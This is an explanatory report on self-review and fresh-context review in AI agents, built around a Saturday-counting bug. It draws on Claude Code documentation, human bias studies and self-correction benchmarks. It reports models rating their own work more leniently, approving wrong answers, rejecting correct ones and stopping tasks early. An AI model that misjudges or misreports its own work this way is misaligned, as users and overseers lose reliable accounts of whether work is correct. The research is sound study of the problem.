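# Fresh-Context Review and Self-Review in AI Agents

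## What self-review and fresh-context review are

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools to read files, run commands and change things. Very often, the same model also checks the result. In self-review, the model checks the work in the session that produced it, with the record of how it was produced still in context. In fresh-context review, a new session, usually of the same model, checks the finished work without that record. Many developers now prefer fresh-context review, arguing that a reviewer that never saw the work being produced has no earlier decisions to defend. That argument combines three questions, and the evidence on each is different: whether models judge their own work more leniently, whether a fresh context is what removes the leniency, and whether the finished work is better as a result.

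### One bug, two reviews

Suppose a user asks an agent for a Python function that counts the business days, Monday to Friday, between two dates. The agent writes a loop that skips any date where `weekday() >= 6`. Python's `weekday()` counts from Monday as 0, so Saturday is 5 and Sunday is 6. The loop therefore skips Sundays but keeps Saturdays, and the function counts six business days in an ordinary week instead of five. The condition should read `>= 5`. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used this bug as one of 150 planted errors in an experiment on different kinds of review.

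In the same session, the user now asks the agent to check the function for errors. The model's input then contains the original request, any plan the agent wrote, the function, and perhaps a closing note saying that the function handles weekends, followed by the request for a check.

The user could instead open a new session and paste in just the function and the requirement that only Monday to Friday count. The new session doesn't include the plan or the closing note. Either review may catch or miss the bug, so a single try is little evidence of which works better.

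Without the requirement, a reviewer can't tell from the condition alone whether `>= 6` is a mistake or a deliberate rule for a firm that works on Saturdays. They have to guess the intention from names and comments in the code.

### Memory as text

A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next words: the conversation so far, the contents of files it has opened, and the output of commands. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, compares this text to working memory in *Context windows*. Some models can hold up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in context. Any other information the model uses is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this parametric memory.

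Writing a date function does not change the model's weights, and the model keeps no memory of its own between requests. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which programs reach Claude is stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation with every request. A session is one continuous run with one such context. Each message in the context has a label. A user turn holds text from someone else, and an assistant turn holds text that counts as the model's own.

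The labels don't have to be accurate. Developers can write assistant turns themselves, as Anthropic notes, and the model then continues from words it never produced. They can also paste a function the model wrote into a user turn. Researchers rely on this to keep a piece of work constant and change only its apparent author.

When people say that a new session has "no memory of writing" the date function, they mean that certain text is absent from its context. Song points out that a new session starts from the same position whether one second or one year has passed since the old one, unlike people, who often see a problem better after a break.

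Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and whether that reasoning stays in the context on later turns depends on the model. Anthropic keeps it by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and strips it for earlier ones. Even in the original session, then, a self-review may have access to the steps that led to `>= 6` or only to the code and the reply that went with it.

### How fresh a subagent is

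An agent can also start a reviewer without a person opening a new window. It can do this with a subagent, a separate model session that it starts for one job. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as an isolated instance with its own context window that returns only the result. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is unusually specific about what passes between an agent and its subagents.

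A subagent there does not get the conversation history or the files that the main agent has read. According to Anthropic, it does get its own standing instructions, a task message from the main agent, the project's instruction files and, for most kinds of subagent, a snapshot of the code repository's state. Anthropic warns in its guide for developers who build their own agents that this context starts fresh but "isn't empty".

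The task message deserves the most suspicion. If the main agent writes "confirm that the weekend check in this function is correct", the reviewer starts with a claim from the session it was meant to be independent of. A note in the project files can also introduce such a claim. Opening a new session by hand does not fully avoid the problem. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes sessions as independent, but each new one loads saved notes from earlier work, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and can read the recent commit history. Those notes or commits may include a claim such as "fixed business-day logic".

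Two kinds of subagent do not start with a fresh context. A fork inherits the entire conversation up to that point, so a review by a fork is self-review. A resumed subagent keeps the full history of its earlier run, so a reviewer resumed for a second review still has its first verdict in context.

The reviewer then reports its findings to the main session, which usually decides which of them to fix. That session still has the whole record of the writing in its context, so it doesn't make this decision from a fresh context.

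### Resets and compaction

Software has two easily confused ways to handle a long session that runs out of context space. A full reset clears the context and starts again, with nothing or with a short handoff note. Compaction continues the session with a shortened history. In Anthropic's example for a chat application, when the context is nearly full, the software holds back the user's next message and asks the model to summarise the conversation. It then replaces the history with the summary and sends the held message. Other versions summarise only the older turns and, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, keep the most recent ones word for word.

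Compaction does not produce a fresh reviewer. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and key code snippets, but Anthropic acknowledges that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. For the date function, that could be close to the worst combination. The summary might well keep the claim "wrote business-day counter, weekends excluded" but lose the user's remark that Saturdays are holidays, which the agent would need to check that claim.

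The drawback of a reset is that the new session has only what the handoff contains. When Anthropic was building a system for coding runs that last for hours, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Shortening the history through compaction alone did not stop this. Resets did, but they used extra tokens, added delay and made the system more complicated. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not have this problem, and the engineers dropped the resets. The example shows that a clean start can remove a behaviour that persists when the history is only shortened, although the behaviour here was stopping too early rather than reviewing work too leniently.

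### What changes and what stays

The table lists the differences between a model reviewing its work in the session where it wrote it and reviewing the same work in a new session.

| What bears on the review | Same session | New session |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of authorship | The work sits in the model's own turn | The work usually arrives in a user turn or a file, often with no author named |
| Reasoning that led to the work | Present, unless the software strips it | Absent, unless the task message repeats it |
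| Earlier approvals | Present, including any "done" or "looks correct" | Absent, unless notes or commit messages carry them |
| Length of the context | Often long | Usually short at the start |
| Knowledge of the requirements | Present, though perhaps far back or only in summary | Present only if someone supplies them |
| Weights and training | The model's own | Identical, if the model is the same |

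Song puts a typical production session at 50,000 tokens or more and a review session at about 5,000. A reviewer that explores a large codebase will soon read far more than 5,000.

The first five rows tend to change together, which makes it hard to tell why a fresh review did better or worse. Song's experiment had four conditions. One reviewer worked in the full original session, and another did the same but could also see its own first review. The other two worked in new sessions, one with the original request and the work, the other with only the work. The full-session and work-only conditions differ in authorship, reasoning, length and requirements. Song (2026) acknowledges in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a later paper that reuses the data, that comparing them does not isolate the effect of context.

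The last row doesn't change. According to the later paper, resetting context, varying timing and rearranging roles all leave the model's training data, weights and systematic biases as they were. Only using a different model changes those, and the change may be small because developers may train different models on similar text.

### Motivated defence, and errors that no session would catch

In this report, "motivated defence" means that the session that produced a piece of work gives it a milder verdict than a session that did not, under the same criteria. One can test for this by asking the original session to rate the date function for correctness from 0 to 10, asking a new session with the same requirement and instructions, and repeating both many times, because models answer differently from run to run. Consistently higher marks from the original session count as motivated defence, whether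 or not anything like a motive lies behind them.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, use a closely related definition. They compare the rating a model gives an action in its own turn with the rating it gives the same action in a user turn in a new context. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the action as more correct, or less risky, in the model's own turn. They distinguish this from self-preference, a tendency to favour one's own outputs over others'. Self-preference can be justified, since a stronger model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Better quality can't explain self-attribution bias, because both ratings are of the same action.

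A gap between the two verdicts doesn't show that authorship caused it. Anthropic reports that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, so a long session might miss a bug that a short one catches even if authorship made no difference. The milder verdict might also be right, so someone has to know how good the work is before calling the original session too lenient. For example, a new session could mark the function down for ignoring public holidays if it wasn't told that the user had asked for that.

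Other errors persist across sessions. In the date function, for example, suppose the model's training left it confusing `weekday()` with `isoweekday()`, a similar Python method that counts from Monday as 1 and so gives 6 for a Saturday. With `isoweekday()`, `>= 6` would be correct. The model would write `weekday() >= 6`, approve the line when asked to check it, and approve it again in each new session. Because the verdicts agree, the error comes from a mistaken belief about Python in the model's weights rather than from motivated defence of its own work.

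Clearing the context cannot help with that kind of error. Running the function on a date known to be a Saturday would expose it, because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A model with different training might catch it too. The distinction matters because both kinds of failure look the same to the user. In each case, the agent checked its work and reported no problem, and the bug shipped.

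### Scoring a review

Studies of review mostly use three numbers. Take a piece of code with five real faults, and a reviewer who reports four findings, two of them right. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reported, 2 out of 5, or 40%. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%

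The ordinary average would be 45%, so the choice of mean hardly matters here. It matters more when a reviewer's precision and recall are far apart. A reviewer who reports only one of the five faults, correctly, has 100% precision and 20% recall. The ordinary average is 60%, but F1 is 33%. A reviewer who reports 25 faults, including all five real ones, has 20% precision and 100% recall, which gives the same F1. A developer may still feel very differently about the two reviewers, because the second one's list includes twenty false alarms to read through.

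The average of F1 scores over many reviews can differ from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall. Those two reviewers have a mean precision of 60% and a mean recall of 60%, which would give an F1 of 60%, but each has an F1 of 33%. Song calculates F1 for each review and then averages the scores, so the published F1 cannot be calculated from the published precision and recall.

All three numbers also depend on a list of the real faults. In Song's experiments, the list contains only the five errors planted in each piece of work, and a program matches the reviewer's findings to it by location and keywords. Reporting a real bug that nobody planted therefore lowers the reviewer's precision.

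F1 does not measure the repair that follows a review. If the reviewer of the date function flags both the weekend condition and a correct line that handles the end date, an agent that acts on both findings fixes one bug and creates another. The new bug is a regression, which is when a review turns correct work into incorrect work. Counting regressions requires testing the code after the changes.

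## The argument for a clean context and the human studies behind it

Anthropic recommends fresh-context review in at least two guides. Its best-practice guide to Claude Code suggests having one session write code and another review it, because a Claude with a fresh context "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". The reviewer sees only the changed lines and the criteria for judging them, "not the reasoning that produced the change". *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to one of Anthropic's models, adds that separate verifiers with a fresh context "tend to outperform self-critique". Neither guide gives data to support this or specifies any tasks, number of trials, or criteria for outperforming.

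A fresh reviewer might be unbiased and still do worse than the writer because it lacks something the writer knew, or it might do better for reasons unrelated to bias.

Song argues that the instructions, intermediate reasoning and trade-offs in a session anchor the model, pulling its later judgements towards them. A model reviewing its work in the original session "does not scrutinize; it rationalizes," Song writes. Song adds that models may go easier on text they take to be their own, and that they lose track of things in long contexts. Song expects a new session to fix all of these problems, but acknowledges not having directly measured models' blind spot for their own output or whether a new session weakens their preference for it.

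### Four premises

The argument needs four premises, and different evidence would refute each of them.

1. Earlier decisions in the context affect later judgement. If the agent's plan and its closing note about weekends make no difference to its verdict on the date function, a new session has nothing to remove. Finding the same verdicts with and without that text, over many runs, would refute this.
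2. The effect favours those decisions. A record can also count against the work, for example if the agent wrote that it wasn't sure how Python numbers Saturday. The premise fails if original sessions mark their work no higher than new sessions with the same requirements do.
3. Removing the text removes the effect. This fails if a new session is just as lenient as the old one, which could happen if the model likes the code because it is the sort of code it tends to write.
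4. The knowledge lost with the text is worth less than the gain. If the finished code has more faults after a fresh review than after a self-review, counting any regressions, this is false even if the other three are true.

The last premise matters most to someone who just wants working code, and Anthropic's advice gives some reason to doubt it. In the Fable 5 guide, Anthropic says that the model tends to perform better when it understands the intent behind a request, which a new session lacks by default. The guide's suggested instruction has subagents verify the work "against the specification", which restores some of the intent. The reviewer still lacks anything the user wanted but didn't include in the specification.

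### Other explanations for a benefit

If new sessions catch the Saturday bug more often than the session that wrote it, defence of an earlier choice is one of at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The original session defends its choices | Leniency grows with the number of earlier commitments to the code in the record, even when the context is short |
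| The turn label alone causes leniency | Moving the code from an assistant turn to a user turn makes the model stricter, with everything else unchanged |
| A shorter context helps | Clearing out unrelated text helps as much as a new session, and long sessions are also worse at reviewing other people's code |
| A second independent attempt helps | Another self-review, run from a copy of the original session, adds as much as a fresh review does |

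The same Claude Code guide offers some support for the explanation from length. Anthropic reports there that a clean session with a better prompt almost always beats a long one full of corrections. But the two sessions differ in both prompt and context, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clean context contributed.

A second attempt can look impressive for purely arithmetical reasons. If one review catches a given bug with probability *p*, two independent reviews of the same quality catch it with probability

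1 − (1 − *p*)²

If two reviews each catch 40% of bugs independently, together they catch 64%. So a team whose catch rate rises from 40% to 64% when it adds a fresh review after its self-review has gained no more than it would from any second review of equal quality. In practice, a second review would probably add less, since two reviews by the same model tend to miss some of the same bugs.

Song included the repeated self-review as a control for this, but the second review was not independent because the model could see the first. A cleaner control would start each review from its own copy of the original session, so that the model could not see one review while writing the other.

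The explanations can all be partly true, but the right fix depends on which one accounts for most of the leniency. If the label is the main cause, a developer can move the code into a user turn and keep all the information in the session. If length is the main cause, trimming the context is enough. A developer has to give up the record of earlier decisions, including any useful knowledge in it, only if that record causes the leniency.

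### Rejecting one's own argument

The closest human parallel is an experiment by Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), reported in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems online. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reason. Immediately afterwards, they saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and they could change their own answers.

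On one of the five problems, the experimenters presented each participant's own answer and argument as the other person's. They told participants who had been wrong that they had originally given the valid answer, and told those who had been right that they had given the most common wrong answer.

Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed the switch. Among the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. Of these remaining participants, those who had argued for an invalid answer rejected their argument more often (66%) than those who had argued for a valid one (41%).

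Trouche and colleagues then ran a second version with 174 people, who gave a quick, intuitive answer before having to justify it. Writing the justification did little to help them tell good answers from bad. On the problem that the experimenters would later switch, 141 people kept their first answer and 23 changed it. They abandoned valid and invalid answers at similar rates (13% and 17%). When those who missed the switch read their own arguments as someone else's, they rejected 58% of them, and again rejected the invalid ones more often (69% against 43%).

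The overall rejection rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who kept whatever answer the experimenters attributed to them would count as having rejected their own argument. In the first experiment, 64 of the 108 people analyzed had started with a wrong answer, so the switch attributed the right one to them. If everyone had kept the attributed answer, the share with a valid answer would have risen from 41% to 59%, close to the actual figure of 62%. The difference in rejection rates between valid and invalid arguments is better evidence, because keeping the attributed answer can't explain why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

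The switch changed two things at once, though. The argument seemed to come from a stranger, and it contradicted the answer the participant now believed they had given. Trouche and colleagues themselves expect people to be careful mainly when they disagree with a conclusion, and superficial when they agree with it, whoever wrote the argument. This complicates the case for fresh-context review, because a new session has no earlier answer that would lead it to disagree with the date function, and it may simply agree with `>= 6`.

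Another weakness is that the analysis excluded people who noticed the switch. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly noticed it, and 41% of those who had answered wrongly, so the analysis left out many of the better reasoners. Discover's magazine article on the study, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, raises the possibility that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

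There is also some evidence against a pure label effect in people. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that gave people equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted. The source did not seem to change how people judged the arguments. Trusting someone else is different from having written the argument oneself, so this doesn't settle the question for people, let alone for models. Researchers have since tested models more directly by keeping the work the same and changing only its apparent author.

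### Remembering the chosen option as better

People also misremember their options in a way that favours the one they chose. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked students to choose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates, each with a mix of good and bad features. After 5 to 45 minutes of other tasks, the students saw a list of features and had to say which option each had belonged to, or whether it was new.

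For two options A and B, the researchers calculated how far each student's answers favoured A:

(share of good features assigned to A + share of bad features assigned to B) − (share of bad features assigned to A + share of good features assigned to B)

They then put the scores on a common scale with an average of zero and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. An average above zero means that students' memories were biased towards the option they had chosen.

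All five groups leaned toward the option they had chosen. The lean averaged 0.22 of a standard deviation for job candidates (142 students), 0.22 for blind dates (75), and 0.35 and 0.44 for two groups choosing roommates (77 and 172). Another 207 students crossed out the roommate they didn't want, and they leaned toward the other one by an average of 0.28. In three of the five groups, the lean extended to features that neither option had, which selective attention at the time of choosing can't explain.

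The choices were hypothetical, so the students had little to defend. Mather and colleagues concluded that the bias does not need a strong emotion or motive, although either could amplify it. People who know which option they picked can infer that it was presumably the better one, and that a good feature therefore more likely belonged to it. This supports the analogy with models, because a language model could draw the same inference from a label even if it has no pride to protect.

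*Memory attributions for choices* (Henkel and Mather, 2007) tested something even closer to a turn label. A week after students had made several such choices, the experimenters told them which options they had chosen, and for two of the four choices in the analysis this reminder was false. Among the 48 students who showed no sign of doubting the reminders, memory favoured the option they had supposedly chosen by 0.50 when the reminder was false and 0.47 when it was true. Being told they had chosen an option was enough to bias their memory in its favour, even when they had actually rejected it.

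Even so, these are studies of memory, and a model reviewing its code doesn't have to remember it, because the date function is in the context word for word. The step from "I chose this" to "this was the better option" might still carry over to models. Henkel and Mather also report that earlier studies found no such bias when people's choices were random. If models behave similarly, a label might have a larger effect when the record includes a deliberate choice between alternatives than when the code only appears in an assistant turn.

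### Throwing good money after bad

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action when one is responsible for starting it. Barry Staw made it famous with an experiment that first appeared in a working paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1974), and then in a journal article in 1976. Staw varied whether participants in a management exercise were personally responsible for an earlier decision, and whether that decision had turned out well or badly. Participants committed more to a failing choice if they had made it themselves.

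Staw's finding hasn't replicated reliably. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition in which participants were responsible and received bad news, and saw no escalation. Some types of participant cut the funding of the division they had previously chosen. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, also found no escalation among 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. FORRT's public atlas of replications, in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, also lists a 2022 study with mixed results on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

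When escalation does occur, it may have less to do with responsibility than Staw's account suggests. People who choose a course of action usually prefer it, while only some of those who inherit one do. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, separated responsibility from preference in two experiments. Responsibility had no effect beyond that of preference, and people who had inherited a course they liked reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it.

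This may be the most worrying of the human results for fresh-context review. A new manager changes an organisation's decisions partly because they may have different preferences. A new session of the same model has the same weights, so it probably has much the same preferences about how to write a date function. If preference explains the leniency, a new session might be almost as lenient as the one that made the original choice.

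Some evidence points the other way. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people responsible for starting a course of action were biased towards reinvesting when they evaluated later information about it, and that this bias accounted for part of their escalation. In *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested the remedy of having one person make the first decision and someone else make the next. They studied a working organisation and found what they call conditional support for the remedy. Researchers have since tested directly whether AI models escalate.

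### Proofreading one's own essay

Proofreading is closer to looking for a bug in a function than evaluating arguments or investments is. In two experiments, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life, and later checked their own and other students' essays for errors such as "student like" instead of "student life". Before checking another student's essay, they had sometimes read an error-free version of it and sometimes not seen it at all.

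When students checked essays 20 minutes after writing, they found fewer errors in their own than in unfamiliar ones. This fits the common belief about fresh eyes, but students who had read the correct version of someone else's essay found more errors in it than students who hadn't. A second experiment, with a two-week gap, suggested that students probably missed errors in their own essays because they knew the text extremely well, not because they had written it.

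Readers who had seen a correct version had an advantage, which is relevant to the premise that the knowledge a fresh reviewer lacks is worth little. A reader who knows what the text is meant to say can spot where it says something else. For the date function, the equivalent knowledge is the requirement that only Monday to Friday count. These results suggest giving the reviewer the requirement even when withholding how the code was written.

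Familiarity may not affect models the way it affects people. People who know a text well tend to read what they expect to see. A model reviewing the function receives every character of it again, but it may not use all of them, and we can't infer from the human result whether it will.

### Reputation, memory and rest

People have reasons that a model lacks for standing by a decision. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication in which 2,754 US adults rated decision-makers. Participants rated those who persisted after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who gave up. With no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. So sticking with a bad project can make others see someone more favorably, even when it wastes money.

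If people escalate to get that reward, having to answer to others for a decision should change how they behave. An earlier experiment reported such effects, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication. The replication's first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible.

A model has no career at stake in its code, and a new session won't be embarrassed by an earlier session's work. A model might still defend its work, either because it learned to write from people who defend theirs or because a conversation that has already called the code correct makes it likely to keep approving. These tendencies would come from patterns in text rather than concern for reputation, and we can't tell from the human studies how strong they are.

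Memory is a more basic difference. Human authors can't erase their memory of writing something, so they wait or ask someone else to review it. Waiting sometimes helps people solve a problem, an effect psychologists call incubation. Song calls it a category error to compare incubation with a new session, because a new session removes information rather than giving the model rest. As evidence, Song cites the finding that reviewing twice was no better than reviewing once. But the second self-review immediately followed the first, so this result can't show whether a delay helps. The point doesn't really need an experiment, since a delay leaves the model's input unchanged.

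Song relies most on the human practice of asking someone else to check the work, citing code review, peer review and editing. Song's explanation for all three is that "the creator knows too much" to judge the work objectively. A colleague reviewing the date function doesn't know why its author wrote `>= 6`, and neither does a new session. But the colleague may also have made a mistake with `weekday()` before and remember that Saturday is 5. A new session of the model that wrote the bug has no such experience unless the first session had it too.

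## Benchmarks of self-critique and self-refinement

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether an answer improves when the model that wrote it criticises and revises it. Their benchmarks score the finished answer, so they give direct evidence of whether review makes the work better. They are weaker evidence about whether a fresh context helps, because hardly any of them ran the same check in both an old session and a new one. The results from 2023 and 2024 also come from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are far weaker than current ones.

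### A model that edits its own drafts

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, gave feedback on it, and rewrote it using the feedback, repeating the last two steps for up to four rounds. The feedback request contained the task and the latest draft, while the rewriting request also contained the earlier drafts and comments. Examples in the prompt taught the model to name the part that needed changing and to propose a change. For instance, good feedback on a slow loop that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* would suggest the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

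Across seven tasks and three models, the loop improved scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-4 sped up 27.3% of programs without the loop and 36.0% with it. In a task that required sentences containing 20 to 30 given words, coverage rose from 15% to 45%. The largest gain was for chat replies, from 25.4% to 74.6%. These two figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be the shares of head-to-head comparisons that the first draft and the revision each won, rather than separate scores.

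Self-refinement barely changed scores on maths problems. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, although its first answers were right on only 74.8%. Even if it approved every right answer, it must also have approved about three-quarters of the wrong ones. It may have been lenient towards its own work, or just bad at marking maths. Madaan and colleagues didn't ask it to mark anyone else's solutions, so their results don't show which.

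In another test, the models were told which answers were wrong and revised only those. GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, while GPT-4 gained less than one.

### Taking away the answer key

Other early studies had reported large gains on reasoning problems, but the researchers had checked the model's answer against the correct one after each round and stopped as soon as they matched. A real user wouldn't have the correct answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the same procedure with and without the correct answers. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer in the same conversation, and answered again. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

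| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised with answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

When the answer key is used to decide which answers to revise, accuracy can't fall, because right answers are never revised. Accuracy fell in every row of the table when models worked without the key. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions per benchmark, so its 2.5-point drop on CommonSenseQA amounts to five questions. GPT-3.5's drop on the same benchmark, measured over 1,221 questions, is much too large to be noise.

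When asked to review its answers on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. One problem asked what a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when the researchers asked it to review the answer and find problems, it replied that it had made a mistake.

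A leading prompt like that one can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 on three prompts with more neutral wording, including one that told the model to assume the answer could be correct or incorrect. None of them raised accuracy on either benchmark. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.5 points, depending on the wording, and Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 58.0%.

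They raised two further objections to earlier work, and both apply to fresh-context review as well. One is that reviews require extra model calls, which a developer could use for something else. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to GSM8K, they reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses. Taking the most common of nine independent answers, a method called self-consistency, reached 88.2%. A single answer scored 76.7%, so the gain from debate could come from having more attempts to choose from, without any useful criticism.

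The other objection is that the reviewer may have better instructions than the writer. In the Self-Refine word task, the request for a first draft didn't clearly ask for all the words, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with GPT-3.5, revision raised word coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added one sentence to the original request, asking for all the words, and first drafts alone reached 81.8%. Revising those drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. Similarly, a fresh reviewer who receives the rule about Monday to Friday will look better than a writer who never did, whatever the session contains.

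### Puzzles with a separate checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, avoided multiple-choice questions because a model that learns its choice is wrong can find the answer by elimination. They gave GPT-4 puzzles that have many possible answers and whose solutions a simple program can check. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

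GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate query asked GPT-4 whether it was correct. If the answer was no, the criticism went back to GPT-4 with the history of earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers compared this with two other setups. In one, a program did the checking in the loop. In the other, GPT-4 got the original puzzle 15 times with no feedback, and the program accepted any correct solution. The first four columns give the share of 100 puzzles solved. The last column comes from a separate, mostly larger set of checks.

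| Puzzle | Single answer | GPT-4 checks | Program checks, reports only right or wrong | 15 tries, no feedback, program checks | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 97.1% |

Out of 100 puzzles, a drop from 5 solved to 3 means little, but a drop from 16 to 2 is serious. GPT-4 found correct colourings but rejected them, then used up its remaining rounds on worse ones. Its criticisms often mentioned connections that weren't in the graph. It judged 72.4% of colourings correctly, but 76.4% of them were wrong, so it would have been more accurate if it had rejected every one.

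This experiment is closer to fresh-context review as defined here, although people often cite it as evidence against self-review, because the check was a separate query built around the proposed solution. GPT-4 was not a competent checker even with a clean query, and its mistakes on colouring came mostly from finding fault wrongly rather than from defending its own answers. The experiment had no same-session check for comparison, so we can't tell whether the separate query helped or hurt.

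Detailed criticism made little difference except in Blocksworld, where pointing out the first mistake raised success from 60% to 87%. In graph colouring, telling GPT-4 about every error, rather than just that its answer was wrong, changed the success rate from 38% to 34%. Outside Blocksworld, most of the benefit came from having many attempts and a program that could recognise a correct one.

### What would count as a fair test

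*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on self-correction up to May 2024. They argue that a fair test of self-correction must start from the best first answer the model can produce with the information available to the reviewer. A study that lets only the reviewer search the web doesn't meet this standard, because the writer could have searched too. Self-Refine doesn't meet it either, because some of its prompts for first drafts contained examples with the wrong target labels. A system tested in these ways may still produce better work than the alternatives, but that is a separate claim, which requires a comparison with other methods that use the same amount of compute.

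By this standard, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone enabled a model to correct itself on general tasks. Models could usually make good use of reliable feedback but struggled to produce it themselves.

The survey makes an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, the model can check each name separately, and one method does this by answering the checking questions without the draft in view. Kamoi and colleagues also expect self-correction to work well in Game of 24, because it is easy to check whether an expression equals 24. But GPT-4 was unreliable at this check in Stechly and colleagues' tests, rejecting a fifth of the correct expressions, including some that it had itself worked out to be 24.

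### When revision pays

Whether revision helps depends on how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right ones it spoils. Suppose a share *a* of the first answers is right. Revision fixes a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. Afterwards, the right answers are those that survived, *a*(1 − *f*), plus those it fixed, (1 − *a*)*c*. Subtracting the starting accuracy gives

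change = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*

A reviewer that fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many of the first answers are right. If 60% are right, accuracy changes by 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.062, a gain of 6.2 percentage points. If 90% are right, it changes by 0.1 × 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.03 = −0.007, a loss of 0.7 points. Accuracy falls in the second case because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

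Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the starting accuracy *a* equals *c*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 87% here. At a starting accuracy of 90%, this reviewer would have to make fewer than 2.2% of right answers wrong for revision to raise accuracy. Both *c* and *f* will change as models improve. The errors a strong model still makes are probably harder to find, but a strong model may also review more carefully.

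Measured rates can be far worse than these. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its solutions to competition maths problems. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. Of all the problems, 4.6% went from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong, so the model fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and spoiled 30% of its right ones. At those rates, revision would raise accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the first answers were right.

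An agent can also limit revision to the answers that a check flags. The share of flagged answers that are wrong then replaces 1 − *a* in the calculation, and revision raises accuracy when that share is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), with *c* and *f* now measured among the flagged answers. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) derives this condition and tests it on LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. A classifier that checked the written arithmetic flagged 540 of 1,319 GSM8K answers, and 473 of those were wrong. This precision of 87.6% looks high enough to make revision safe.

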